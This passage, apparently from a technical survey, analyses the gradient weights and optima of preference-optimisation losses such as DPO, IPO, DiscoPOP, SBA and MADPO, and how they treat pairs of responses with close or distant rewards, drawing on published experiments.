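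The gradient weights lead to the same conclusion. Suppose a dataset records many verdicts on one pair, and y_w wins a share q of them. Each verdict for y_w pushes its lead up with weight w(z), and each verdict against pushes it down with weight w(−z). The pushes balance when

q · w(z) = (1 − q) · w(−z)

For the logistic loss, the balance point is z = log(q/(1 − q)), which grows without limit as q approaches 1. For the squared loss, it is z = 2q − 1, which never exceeds 1. At q = 0.73, the balance point is 1.0 for the logistic loss and 0.46 for the squared loss. At q = 0.9999, the values are 9.2 and 0.9998.

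Azar and colleagues introduced an example with only three possible responses, and Tang and colleagues ran it with six losses. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third. The dataset contains only three verdicts: the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the first beats the third. With β = 1, the squared loss is at its minimum when the first response has a probability of 56%. Training with the hinge loss stops at about 67%. The logistic loss has no minimum at any finite margin, so the first response's probability approaches 100%. Tang and colleagues found the same for the exponential and Savage losses. For these three losses, changing β only affects how fast this happens.

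It is less clear how much this matters for a real model. Tang and colleagues found the logistic loss reasonably well behaved in practice, and they point out that real preferences are almost never certain. But a pair with a single recorded verdict still looks certain, which weakens the point about uncertainty. A better defence of the logistic loss is that training ends long before the limit. In the three-response example, the lead under this loss grows roughly as the logarithm of training time.

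*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises a different objection that applies to both IPO and DPO. IPO keeps the ratio between the two responses' probabilities near its reference value, but both probabilities can change a lot while that ratio stays the same. Limiting ρ on the recorded pairs therefore doesn't restore the KL penalty that the derivation started from. Methods that weight the chosen and rejected responses separately address what happens to each one.

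### The GPO experiments

Tang and colleagues tested the account on summarisation, using a dataset of human comparisons between pairs of summaries. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model to judge summaries, then relabelled the whole dataset with its preferences and treated those as the ground truth. They trained much smaller models with six losses, each at a range of β values and two learning rates, for 20,000 steps. Every 2,000 steps, the judge compared each model's summaries with those of a fixed, strong opponent.

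For each loss, the win rate first rose as the model moved away from its reference, then fell. The six curves of win rate against KL divergence looked much alike, with similar peaks at a similar divergence. The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best with β at about 1, and most of the others with β at about 10. At large β, the KL divergence was lowest for the squared and truncated quadratic losses, higher for the hinge loss, and highest for the logistic, exponential and Savage losses.

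This order fits the explanation based on large margins but not the one based on the ratio at z = 0. If the ratio determined the order, the exponential loss would constrain the model as strongly as the squared loss, and the hinge loss would constrain it least. The ratio also predicts a twofold difference in the best β between the squared and logistic losses, but the experiment found a roughly tenfold difference. The tenfold figure is itself uncertain, because Tang and colleagues put the logistic loss's best overall β at about 1 elsewhere in the same experiment.

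A second test used the original human labels for training and PaLM 2, a Google language model, to compare 2,000 summaries with those of the reference model. Every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1. The losses reached similar peak results in both tests, but only the first supported the prediction that different losses need different values of β.

A follow-up from the same group suggests that the choice of loss was not the main constraint. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept IPO's loss and changed the source of the responses. They trained one model on a fixed dataset and another on its own fresh responses, ranked by a preference model trained on that same dataset. Training on fresh responses generally gave better results at a given KL divergence and reached higher peak performance on all four datasets.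 The gap persisted when they replaced IPO with a loss that doesn't contrast two responses.

### Later comparisons

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the largest controlled comparison since then, covering 20 variants of DPO, including the hinge loss and IPO. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model five times with each variant and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the variants beat DPO, and only SimPO differed significantly, scoring 11.5 percentage points lower. Li concludes that the choice of loss function changes accuracy by about one point, while model size changes it by about 50.

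The result agrees with GPO's finding that the losses perform alike, but it is weaker confirmation than one would expect from 100 training runs. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across its five runs, and one variant's 4.1-point gain was not significant in the corrected test, so gains of a few points could have gone undetected. Li also fixed β at 0.1 throughout, whereas GPO claims that the losses match once each has a suitable β. In a smaller comparison in the same paper, IPO beat DPO by 3.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters and lost by 2.5 points at 7 billion. The estimate of one point may therefore be too low. On MATH, a harder set of problems, five quite different training methods finished within 0.54 points of each other.

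In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model for chat with three of the losses in the table, all at β = 0.05. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the logistic loss scored 7.89, the hinge loss 7.88 and the squared loss 7.84. The logistic and hinge losses differed more on summarisation. The logistic loss's summaries beat the human-preferred ones 88% of the time, or 83% after adjustment for length, while the hinge loss's figures were 83% and 63%. This doesn't refute GPO, since they did not tune β for each loss on summarisation, but it does show how much can depend on tuning. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes tuning as both unavoidable and resource-intensive across these methods.

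In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) tuned each method separately, on a task that required little enough compute to allow it. A simulated four-legged robot that could already walk had to learn from preference pairs to walk without using one leg. The simulator computes the true reward, so no judge is needed. On clean data, DPO scored 3,528 and IPO 3,618, with standard errors of about 50, while SLiC-HF scored 3,255.

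They then removed the hinge's corner, so that every pair gets the same weight however large its lead. This version scored 3,774. They also searched automatically for better losses, and those they found tended to give a pair more weight as its lead grew, whereas DPO gives it less. On this evidence, a loss that stops training on a pair early seems to waste useful signal.

On language models, however, the losses found by the unrestricted search did poorly. Alfano and colleagues suggest that the robot data covered most of the situations the robot could meet, while a preference dataset covers a tiny part of what a language model can write, so a loss whose weight never falls leads to over-optimisation. This fits Tang and colleagues' account of why stopping helps. The results were inconclusive in a milder test on language models, which raised SimPO's target margin γ from 0 to 10 and so kept the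 weight close to 1 for far longer. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 30.5% to 33.6% with one dataset and stayed at about 27.5% with another. Win rates in their experiments have a standard error of about 1.6 points.

### A discovered loss whose first step goes backwards

Lu and colleagues also used a language model to invent new losses. They showed GPT-4 several known losses with their MT-Bench scores, asked for a new one as code, trained a model with it, and returned the score with a request for another. After about 100 candidates they singled out one that they named DiscoPOP. It blends the logistic and exponential losses, with a switch that depends on the margin:

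φ(z) = (1 − σ(z/τ)) · log(1 + exp(−z)) + σ(z/τ) · exp(−z)

For clearly negative margins it is almost the logistic loss, and for clearly positive ones almost the exponential loss. At z = 0, where the switch is halfway, the exponential loss is 1 and the logistic loss only log 2 ≈ 0.693. Moving to the right there has two effects. Each component falls, which contributes −0.75 to the slope, and the blend shifts towards the larger component, which contributes (1 − log 2)/(4τ). The slope at zero is therefore

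φ′(0) = 0.307/(4τ) − 0.75

The slope at zero is positive whenever τ is below about 0.10. Lu and colleagues use τ = 0.05, which gives a slope of +0.78 and therefore a gradient weight of −0.78. Tang and colleagues require a loss to decrease at zero, which rules out a positive slope there.

Every pair starts at z = 0, so in the first step every pair has the same negative weight. The first update is DPO's first update with the sign reversed: it makes the rejected responses more likely relative to the chosen ones. The weights at other margins, with β = 0.05 as in the search, show how far the reversal extends:

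| Relative margin ρ | DPO weight | DiscoPOP weight |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| −5 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| −2.4 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.78 |
| 1.4 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The weight is negative between ρ = −2.4 and ρ = 1.4, so a pair's own gradient lowers ρ toward −2.4, a local minimum of the loss. Outside that interval the weight is positive. (Lu and colleagues label the two endpoints as values of βρ, but their reported losses match only if the numbers are values of ρ.)

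Training nevertheless works at β = 0.05, probably because the interval is narrow. Whole responses have log-probabilities in the tens or hundreds, so updates for other pairs can easily move a pair across an interval of width four. The failures at other settings support this explanation. At β = 0.01 the interval is five times as wide in ρ, from about −12 to 7. Lu and colleagues trained a small model at that setting to write positive film reviews, and it got stuck writing mostly negative ones. At β = 2.5 and above, training collapsed after a spike in the loss.

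They suggest that the local minimum may usefully trap wrong or doubtful labels. After training on the film reviews, 1.35% of the pairs lay inside the interval. A separate sentiment model scored both reviews in each pair, and the two scores differed by an average of 0.98 for pairs inside the interval, against 3.9 for the rest.

The breakdown of the remaining pairs is evidence against the idea. Pairs below the interval, which the model clearly misranks, have an average score difference of 1.14, and pairs above it average 4.09. The published table swaps these two figures, but only this assignment reproduces the overall average of 3.86. Pairs with similar scores are thus nearly as common among ordinary mistakes as in the supposed trap. The likelier explanation is that similar reviews are hard to rank.

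DiscoPOP's results were good but not clearly better than DPO's. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-controlled win rate was 14.8%, against 12.8% for the DPO model that Lu and colleagues trained and 14.7% for a published DPO model with the same starting point. The standard errors were about 0.7 points. On summarisation, DPO did as well as DiscoPOP or slightly better.

A second loss from the search did about as well with a much simpler rule, which halves the logistic weight for misranked pairs. Outside its reversed interval, DiscoPOP also shifts weight towards correctly ranked pairs, giving them more weight than DPO does and badly misranked pairs about the same. This shift may be what helped, and the backward first step may be an accident that did not stop DiscoPOP from working well.

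### Different weights, same optimum

Changing the weights usually changes the margin at which training would settle, as the comparison of the logistic and squared losses at q = 0.73 showed. When a new loss does better, it is therefore hard to tell whether the improvement comes from that margin or from how training approaches it. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) separates these effects with a family of losses, Bregman preference optimisation (BPO), whose members all have the same optimum as DPO, given a model flexible enough to reach it.

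They work with the ratio R = exp(−z), which is 1 at the start of training and shrinks as the chosen response pulls ahead. At the optimum, R equals the odds that the chosen response loses. Any smooth, strictly convex function h defines a measure of the distance between R and those odds, known as a Bregman divergence. Nobody knows the odds for an individual pair, but Kim and colleagues show that the average distance equals, up to a constant, the average of

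h′(R)R − h(R) − h′(1/R)

which needs only the recorded verdicts. One choice of h gives DPO. Differentiating the expression shows what the members of the family have in common: their weights all satisfy w(z) = exp(−z) · w(−z). Inserting this into the balance condition gives z = log(q/(1 − q)), DPO's answer, for every h. The choice of h sets how much total weight goes to pairs at a given distance from zero, and the fixed ratio between w(z) and w(−z) keeps the optimum in place.

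Their preferred version, SBA, has a parameter λ that shifts this emphasis. It has the weight

w(z) = (exp(−(λ + 1)z) + exp(λz)) / 4

which equals 0.5 at z = 0, like DPO's:

| Loss | z = −3 | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| SBA, λ = −0.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| SBA, λ = 0 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| SBA, λ = 1 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 5.0 |

Kim and colleagues describe a larger λ as prioritising "confident" samples over those where the model is unsure. The table shows that these include confident mistakes, which gain even more weight than confident successes. At λ = 1, the weight on a correctly ranked pair grows with its lead, as in the losses that Alfano and colleagues found. If every verdict on a pair favours the same response, nothing stops the lead from growing. A loss that shares DPO's optimum therefore also has this weakness, which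 IPO was meant to remove.

In the experiments, raising λ from −0.5 spread the margins more widely and improved the quality and variety of the text, up to a point. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, GPT-4 preferred SBA's answers to the human-preferred ones 57% of the time, against 48.5% for DPO. Other members of the family scored between 48.5% and 51%. All the win rates in that experiment are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 comparisons and a standard error of about 3.5 points. AlpacaEval 2 provides broader evidence. On that benchmark, SBA raised the length-controlled win rate of a Mistral 7B model from 15.1% to 19.1% when applied to DPO, and from 21.5% to 23.7% when applied to SimPO.

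These gains conflict with a common way of deciding whether two methods are different. Gaikwad counts two losses as equivalent if they lead to the same ranking of responses and the same optimal decisions. By that standard, nine other methods are the same as DPO, including conservative DPO, which subtracts a constant from every gradient weight to allow for wrong labels. IPO and SLiC-HF each fall into a separate class. But a shared optimum only describes where unlimited training would end. Kruzhilov cautions that training on losses with identical minimisers can follow different paths over a finite run, and preference training typically lasts only a few passes through the data. In that time, the weights determine which pairs the model learns to rank and which it learns little from.

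## When updates favour comparisons with similar rewards

Each pair of responses has several kinds of reward, and the two responses can have similar rewards of one kind but very different rewards of another. Papers on preference optimisation sometimes describe a smoothed loss as concentrating training on pairs with similar rewards. Whether this is accurate depends on which kind of reward is meant. The sigmoid loss seems to fit the description, since its gradient weight σ(z)σ(−z) peaks at z = 0.

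### Three meanings of "similar"

- The implicit rewards are similar when the scaled margin z is near zero. This kind of closeness changes as the model trains.
- The latent rewards are similar when the gap Δ* is near zero. This gap stays fixed during training, but nobody can observe it.
- The scores from a reward model or a judge model are similar. Developers can compute these scores easily, but a different scorer may give different ones.

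*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair on which these measures favour different answers. The pair comes from a dataset built for SimPO, in which a reward model picked the winners. The reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, so the wrong answer became the chosen response. The language model's implicit rewards favoured the correct answer by 5.5. The comparison is not close by either measure.

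Implicit and external reward margins are only loosely related in general. In *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), implicit rewards on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, correlated weakly with an external reward model's scores. Some pairs with a large positive implicit margin had a strongly negative external one. Implicit margins from Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters agreed closely, so random variation between training runs does not fully explain the mismatch. External margins also varied between reward models, and some pairs with the largest margins under one model were ambiguous under another of similar quality.

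### The peak at zero margin

If "similar" refers to implicit rewards, the claim is true of the sigmoid loss. It is only half true of the logistic loss. Each loss's weight, divided by its own weight at z = 0, shows the difference:

| Scaled margin z | Sigmoid loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.03 | 1.99 |
| −2 | 0.42 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Among correctly ranked pairs, both losses give the most weight to those with the closest rewards. Among misranked pairs, the logistic loss gives more weight as the reward gap grows, while the sigmoid loss gives less. The logistic loss gives a pair at z = −5 about twice the weight of a pair at zero, and the sigmoid loss gives it almost none. In Huang and colleagues' example, where z = −5.5, the logistic loss would push the model towards the wrong answer with a weight of 0.996, and the sigmoid loss with a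 weight of 0.004.

A sigmoid somewhere in the formula is not enough to produce a peak where one expects it. One term of the loss in *SLIME* (2026) multiplies a hinge by a sigmoid factor:

max(0, m_h − m) · σ(−κ(m − m_s))

Here m is the raw margin, m_h is a "hard" margin at which the term reaches zero, m_s is a "soft" margin, and κ sets the sharpness. The paper describes the factor as prioritising pairs between the two margins. Differentiating the product gives the weight below m_h:

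w(m) = σ(−u) + κ(m_h − m) · σ(u)σ(−u), where u = κ(m − m_s)

When m_s is below m_h, this weight always peaks below m_s and falls throughout the interval from m_s to m_h. With m_s = 1, m_h = 3 and κ = 1, it peaks at 1.34 near m = −0.4, then drops from 1.00 to 0.12 between m = 1 and m = 3, the region that is meant to have priority. A pair at m = −10 still gets a weight of 1.00. The term therefore behaves much more like a hinge than a sigmoid loss.

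None of these differences exists at DPO's first step, because all pairs start at z = 0. The two responses in each pair then have equal implicit rewards, even when any rater would strongly prefer one of them. Methods without a reference model, such as SimPO, give pairs different weights from the start.

### Pairs that really are close

Take two responses, A and B, before anyone has compared them. Let Δ* be A's true reward minus B's, and let z be the model's scaled margin for A over B. The weight σ(−z) depends on the model and not on Δ*, but Δ* still affects training because it determines how often each response is labelled as preferred.

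Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater picks A with probability σ(Δ*), and the logistic loss then pushes z up with weight σ(−z). Otherwise the rater picks B, and the loss pushes z down with weight σ(z). The signed coefficient on z is therefore

- +σ(−z) with probability σ(Δ*)
- −σ(z) with probability σ(−Δ*)

The two values always differ by exactly 1, because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. *PORT* (2026) uses the same fact in the form f′(x) + f′(−x) = −1, where f is the logistic loss. The coefficient is thus the verdict, counted as 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins, minus the model's predicted probability σ(z). Its average and variance follow at once:

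mean = σ(Δ*) − σ(z)

variance = σ(Δ*)σ(−Δ*)

At the start of training, with z = 0, this gives:

| True gap Δ* | Better response wins | Mean coefficient | Standard deviation | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.025 | 0.50 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 0.44 | 4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.45 | 0.21 | 1 |

The last column gives the number of independent verdicts on the same pair needed for the mean coefficient to equal its standard error. At z = 0, each coefficient is either +0.5 or −0.5, so one verdict pushes z equally hard whether the pair is truly close or lopsided. For the close pair, the push goes the wrong way 47.5% of the time, so truly close pairs supply mostly noise at the start. Most datasets have one verdict per pair, so this noise can only average out across different pairs that share features.

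Reinforcement learning treats close pairs differently because it uses the rewards themselves. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) compares the two updates for a pair of responses. Both point in the same direction, but the reinforcement-learning update is multiplied by the reward gap, while the preference update is multiplied by a coefficient based on the model's own margin. In reinforcement learning, a pair with a gap of 3 therefore counts 30 times as much as a pair with a gap of 0.1.

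DPO's first step is surprisingly close to this on average, with a ratio of 18. σ(Δ*) − 1/2 is roughly Δ*/4 for small gaps and flattens out for larger ones. DPO isn't given the gap, but raters reveal it by how consistently they choose the same response.

The same calculation for the sigmoid loss has a different outcome. Its weight is the same at z and −z, so a verdict for A pushes z up exactly as hard as a verdict for B pushes it down:

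mean = σ(z)σ(−z) · (2σ(Δ*) − 1)

The mean coefficients of the two losses start in the same proportion and then part ways:

| Margin z | Logistic, Δ* = 0.1 | Logistic, Δ* = 3 | Sigmoid, Δ* = 0.1 | Sigmoid, Δ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.45 | 0.012 | 0.23 |
| 1 | −0.21 | 0.22 | 0.010 | 0.18 |
| 3 | −0.43 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.041 |
| 5 | −0.47 | −0.04 | 0.0003 | 0.006 |

At any given margin, the sigmoid loss pushes the pair with the large latent gap 18 times as hard, on average, as the truly close pair. The claim that updates favour similar rewards is therefore wrong for latent rewards if it refers to the average push at equal margins. It becomes partly true later in training, once the model has learned something about quality and gives lopsided pairs larger margins. If the model's margins equal the true gaps, individual sigmoid updates are largest for truly close pairs, but they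 mostly cancel. The average push is greatest at a gap of about 1.3, where the better response wins 79% of the time.

### The gap that each loss recovers

The sign changes in the logistic columns matter more than the sizes. The logistic loss's balance point, log(q/(1 − q)), equals the true gap Δ* under Bradley–Terry, so its updates on average reduce any margin that exceeds Δ*. The sigmoid loss's average update favours the response that wins more often at any margin, though it weakens as the margin becomes large, so the model learns which response wins more often but not by how much.

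Other losses fall in between. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos, in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification*, list the value at which several classification losses settle for a given probability of winning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, and with the losses in the form used for preference pairs, these values become:

| Loss | Settles at | Δ* = 0.1 | Δ* = 1 | Δ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
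| Logistic | Δ* | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Savage | Δ* | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Exponential | Δ*/2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Squared | 2σ(Δ*) − 1 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Hinge | 1 if Δ* > 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | No finite value | – | – | – |

The hinge loss also discards the size of the gap. The exponential loss only halves the gap, which a developer could undo by rescaling, while the squared loss compresses large gaps. Tang and colleagues note that when the model has to give each response a single reward, the squared loss recovers each response's average win rate against the responses in the dataset, apart from constants. Whether an IPO-trained model gives two responses similar rewards therefore depends partly on which other responses they were compared with.

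The Savage loss is the interesting entry. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos built it backwards, by first choosing the relation between score and probability that logistic regression uses and then deriving a loss that has it. The result recovers the full gap, although it gives bad mistakes little weight. Its average coefficient is

2σ(z)σ(−z) · (σ(Δ*) − σ(z))

This is the logistic average multiplied by a factor that peaks at zero margin. A loss can therefore give the most weight to pairs with close implicit rewards, and the model can still learn how far apart the responses are.

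Because the sigmoid loss is symmetric, training with it teaches a model only which response wins. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies losses for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant. Differentiating that condition shows that the weights at z and −z must be equal, so the average update to a pair's margin never changes sign. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) lists the unhinged loss, 1 − z, as another symmetric loss. It has the same limitation, even though its weight is 1 at every margin and so does not favour pairs with similar rewards.

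Training can still improve a model without information about the size of the reward gap. Nishimori and colleagues prove that if a reward ranks all responses correctly, the model that is optimal for that reward under the KL penalty has a higher expected true reward than the reference model. A correct order guarantees that probability moves towards better responses, but not that the right amount moves. If one response is barely better than another, a model trained only on their order may stop producing the second entirely, which greatly increases KL divergence for almost no gain in reward. Under Tang and Feng's model of raters, the verdicts contain no information about the size of the gap, so the sigmoid loss discards none.

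The logistic loss recovers the reward gap only if Bradley–Terry holds and data are plentiful. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the expected loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities of winning. If some set of rewards reproduces all the true probabilities, minimising the loss recovers those probabilities. Otherwise, training finds the closest probabilities that any set of rewards can produce.

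In a test of this, a small neural network scored 16 items. Its predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons and 2.8 points with 131,072. With preferences altered so that no rewards could reproduce them, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, although the learned rewards kept getting closer to the best available ones. Even when rewards could reproduce the preferences, recovering the gaps between rewards took far more comparisons than there were items.

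Errors in the perceived rewards also shrink the recovered gap. Deng and colleagues suppose that a labeller perceives the gap as Δ* plus a random error, then samples a verdict based on the perceived gap. The extra randomness makes lopsided comparisons less predictable, so they resemble closer ones. With a true gap of 3 and a normal error with standard deviation 2, the better response wins 87% of the time instead of 95%, and the logistic loss is minimised at a gap of about 1.9.

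### Close scores from a reward model

The averages above no longer apply when a reward model picks the winners. Huang and colleagues point out that in typical datasets of this kind, the higher-scoring response always becomes the chosen one, with no random draw. A pair whose scores differ by 0.1 therefore gets the same label as a pair whose scores differ by 3. If the two pairs have the same margin z, every loss in the table also gives them the same weight.

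The labels therefore contain no information about the score gap, and the logistic loss can no longer recover it. The loss pushes both margins up without limit, as it does for any pair with a single recorded verdict. A developer who wants training to depend on the scores has to add them explicitly, for instance as a weight or a target margin.

The two kinds of similarity can partly coincide in a dataset, as they did in Lu and colleagues' film-review experiment. A sigmoid loss would have given more weight to the pairs near zero margin and little to the clearly misranked ones, even though the gap between paired sentiment scores was nearly the same in both groups.

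Close pairs can be mislabelled even when the labels are not drawn at random. Suppose the reward model's error in the gap is normal with standard deviation 1. It then ranks the worse response higher in 46% of pairs with a true gap of 0.1, but in only about 0.1% of pairs with a true gap of 3. Deng and colleagues also argue for large margins on the grounds that errors seldom reverse them.

### Why close comparisons can still be informative

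Noisy verdicts can still be informative. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives the example of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability. The result of a match between near equals helps to estimate their abilities because it is unpredictable.

Fisher information makes this precise. It measures how sharply the data pin down an unknown quantity, and for large samples its inverse is the squared standard error of the best estimate. For one comparison, it equals the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood. That slope is the verdict minus the predicted probability, the same coefficient as before. When the model's margin is correct, the information about the margin is therefore

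σ(z)σ(−z)

It is 0.25 for a close pair and 0.045 at z = 3. The variance that counted as noise in the first updates thus reappears as information about the gap. Both descriptions are right because they concern different goals, as an example with 100 verdicts on one pair shows:

| True gap | Standard error of the estimated gap | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 4.4 |
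| 3 | 0.47 | 6.4 |

Close comparisons are good for measuring rewards but poor for establishing which response is better. The verdicts measure the gap more than twice as precisely for the close pair as for the lopsided one, but the close pair's estimate of 0.1, with a standard error of 0.2, could easily have the wrong sign.

Pukdee and colleagues trained networks on two sets of rewards that ranked the items identically, but in one set the rewards were spread out evenly so that no two were very close. The evenly spread rewards led to more accurate rankings, with the largest gains on pairs whose rewards were closest in the other set. The advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

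#### Curvature is not weight

The formula σ(z)σ(−z) has now appeared in two roles, and confusing them is an easy way to arrive at the claim that DPO favours close pairs:

| Quantity | Formula | z = −5 | z = 0 | z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss, gradient weight | σ(−z) | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| Logistic loss, curvature | σ(z)σ(−z) | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| Sigmoid loss, gradient weight | σ(z)σ(−z) | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.007 |

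For the logistic loss, σ(z)σ(−z) is the curvature, or how fast the slope changes, and this equals the Fisher information. Gradient descent uses the slope and ignores the curvature, so a peak in the curvature gives close pairs no extra weight. Newton's method does use it, but as a divisor. For a single pair, its step in z is

σ(−z) / (σ(z)σ(−z)) = 1 + exp(−z)

This is 2 at z = 0 and 149 at z = −5. Where the curvature is high, the method takes a shorter step.

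Gradient descent on the sigmoid loss weights each pair by the formula for its Fisher information, but this does not make the loss better at extracting that information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, minimising the logistic loss maximises the likelihood, whereas the sigmoid loss has no minimum at a finite reward gap. High Fisher information is a reason to ask a rater about a pair, but not by itself a reason to give that pair the most weight in training once the rater has answered.

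#### Close in reward, different in content

A developer also needs more than information about a single margin, because the model has to learn something that carries over to other prompts. Shen and colleagues calculate the information for a reward that is a weighted sum of known features of a response. Each comparison contributes σ(z)σ(−z) multiplied by the products of the differences between the two responses' features. The outcome of comparing two identical responses is as uncertain as possible, but the comparison adds no information because their features do not differ.

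With a single feature, one factor rises as the other falls, because responses with nearly equal rewards must also have nearly equal features. The contribution is then proportional to z²σ(z)σ(−z), where z is the reward gap. It is greatest at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time, and is about 175 times smaller at a gap of 0.1. With many features, two responses can have equal rewards but very different features, and comparing them can be highly informative. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend varied responses with moderate differences in reward.

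Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, prove a related result for DPO itself. They give upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO-trained model falls short of the optimum. The choice of pairs enters both bounds through one matrix, which measures how differently the two responses in each pair depend on the model's parameters. The factor σ(z)σ(−z) does not appear in this matrix. Rewards are assumed to be bounded, so the factor stays above a fixed positive value and is absorbed into the constants. The theorem therefore favours pairs with different content but gives little guidance on whether their rewards should be close. It also implies that near-duplicate responses leave some parameter directions unlearnable, no matter how many comparisons raters make.

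In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep the gap in correctness the same while varying the content. They trained models to write code, using solutions that passed all the tests as chosen responses and solutions that failed at least one as rejected responses. A model's own failures tend to be near misses. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, a near miss might return zero whenever all the numbers are negative, while a cruder failure returns the smallest number. Pairing the correct answer with either failure gives a starting weight of 1/2, but the near miss shares most of its features with the correct answer, so subtracting one gradient from the other leaves little contrast on the main skill.

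Failures from smaller models worked better than a model's own at every size tested, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. For a 14-billion-parameter model, switching from its own failures to those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised the share of correct solutions from 59.7% to 63.3%. Failed solutions moved to unrelated prompts still worked better than gibberish of the same length, so sharper contrast on the particular problem is not the whole explanation.

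## Experiments that raise or lower the weight of close comparisons

Researchers have tried giving close comparisons more weight in training and giving them less, and both approaches have produced gains. The studies rarely agree on which pairs are close because they measure the gap between responses differently, using a reward model's scores, a language model's implicit rewards, a person's stated strength of preference, or an exact objective. Working out the weights also shows that several methods treat close pairs differently from what their descriptions suggest.

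### Amplifying pairs that a reward model scores as close

A single β may not suit every pair. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, argues that pairs with a wide gap need a high β, to prevent overfitting, and that pairs with a narrow gap need a low one, so that the model picks up a subtle preference. Rho's method, MADPO, imitates this with one fixed weight per pair. It starts with an ordinary reward model trained on the preference data, which supplies the gap h, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The size of the gap determines a coefficient c:

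c(|h|) = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / (1 + ((c_max − 1)/(1 − c_min)) · exp(λ(|h| − h₀)))

This coefficient is close to c_max, which is above 1, for narrow gaps. It equals 1 at a threshold h₀ and falls towards c_min, which is below 1, for wide gaps. The constant λ sets how sharply it falls. MADPO then multiplies DPO's loss on each pair by

w(h) = σ(c(|h|) · h) / σ(h) if h > −h₀, and w(h) = 1 otherwise

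With c_min = 0, c_max = 4, h₀ = 7 and λ = 1, the weights are:

| Reward-model gap h | Weight |
|---|---|
| −7 or below | 1 |
| −3 | 0.0002 |
| −1 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.05 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.53 |

This weighting is odd for a method that amplifies close pairs. A pair with equal scores keeps exactly its DPO weight, and a pair with a positive gap gets between half and twice its DPO weight under any settings. The large changes occur when the gap is negative. If the reward model scores the rejected response higher by 1, the pair loses 93% of its weight, and at 3 it effectively drops out of training.

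Suppose that Bradley–Terry holds and the reward model is right about the gap. For any pair closer than h₀, the weight averaged over possible verdicts is then σ(ch) + σ(−ch) = 1, so MADPO gives close pairs no extra weight in total. It shifts weight from verdicts for the worse response to verdicts for the better one, and the margin settles at c · h instead of h. The better response in a pair with a gap of 1 wins 73% of the time, but MADPO trains the model as if it won 98%.

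The target for wide gaps changes much less. Rho states that this target also becomes c · h, but the proof covers only close pairs. In the example, with a gap of 12, the verdicts for the two responses balance at a margin of 11.4, whereas c · h would be about 0.1.

Rho tested MADPO with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and 97,712 pairs of Reddit post summaries that people had compared. Gemini 3 Flash judged summaries of 1,000 held-out posts twice, with the order swapped, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. MADPO's net win rate, wins minus losses, was 31–35% against DPO and 65–68% against IPO, depending on the sampling temperature. It was 2–11% against β-DPO, which raises β for batches with a large average implicit margin and favours pairs near a target margin. The standard error of a net win rate on 1,000 posts is at most 3.2 points, so sampling error could explain the smaller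 leads over β-DPO but not the lead over DPO.

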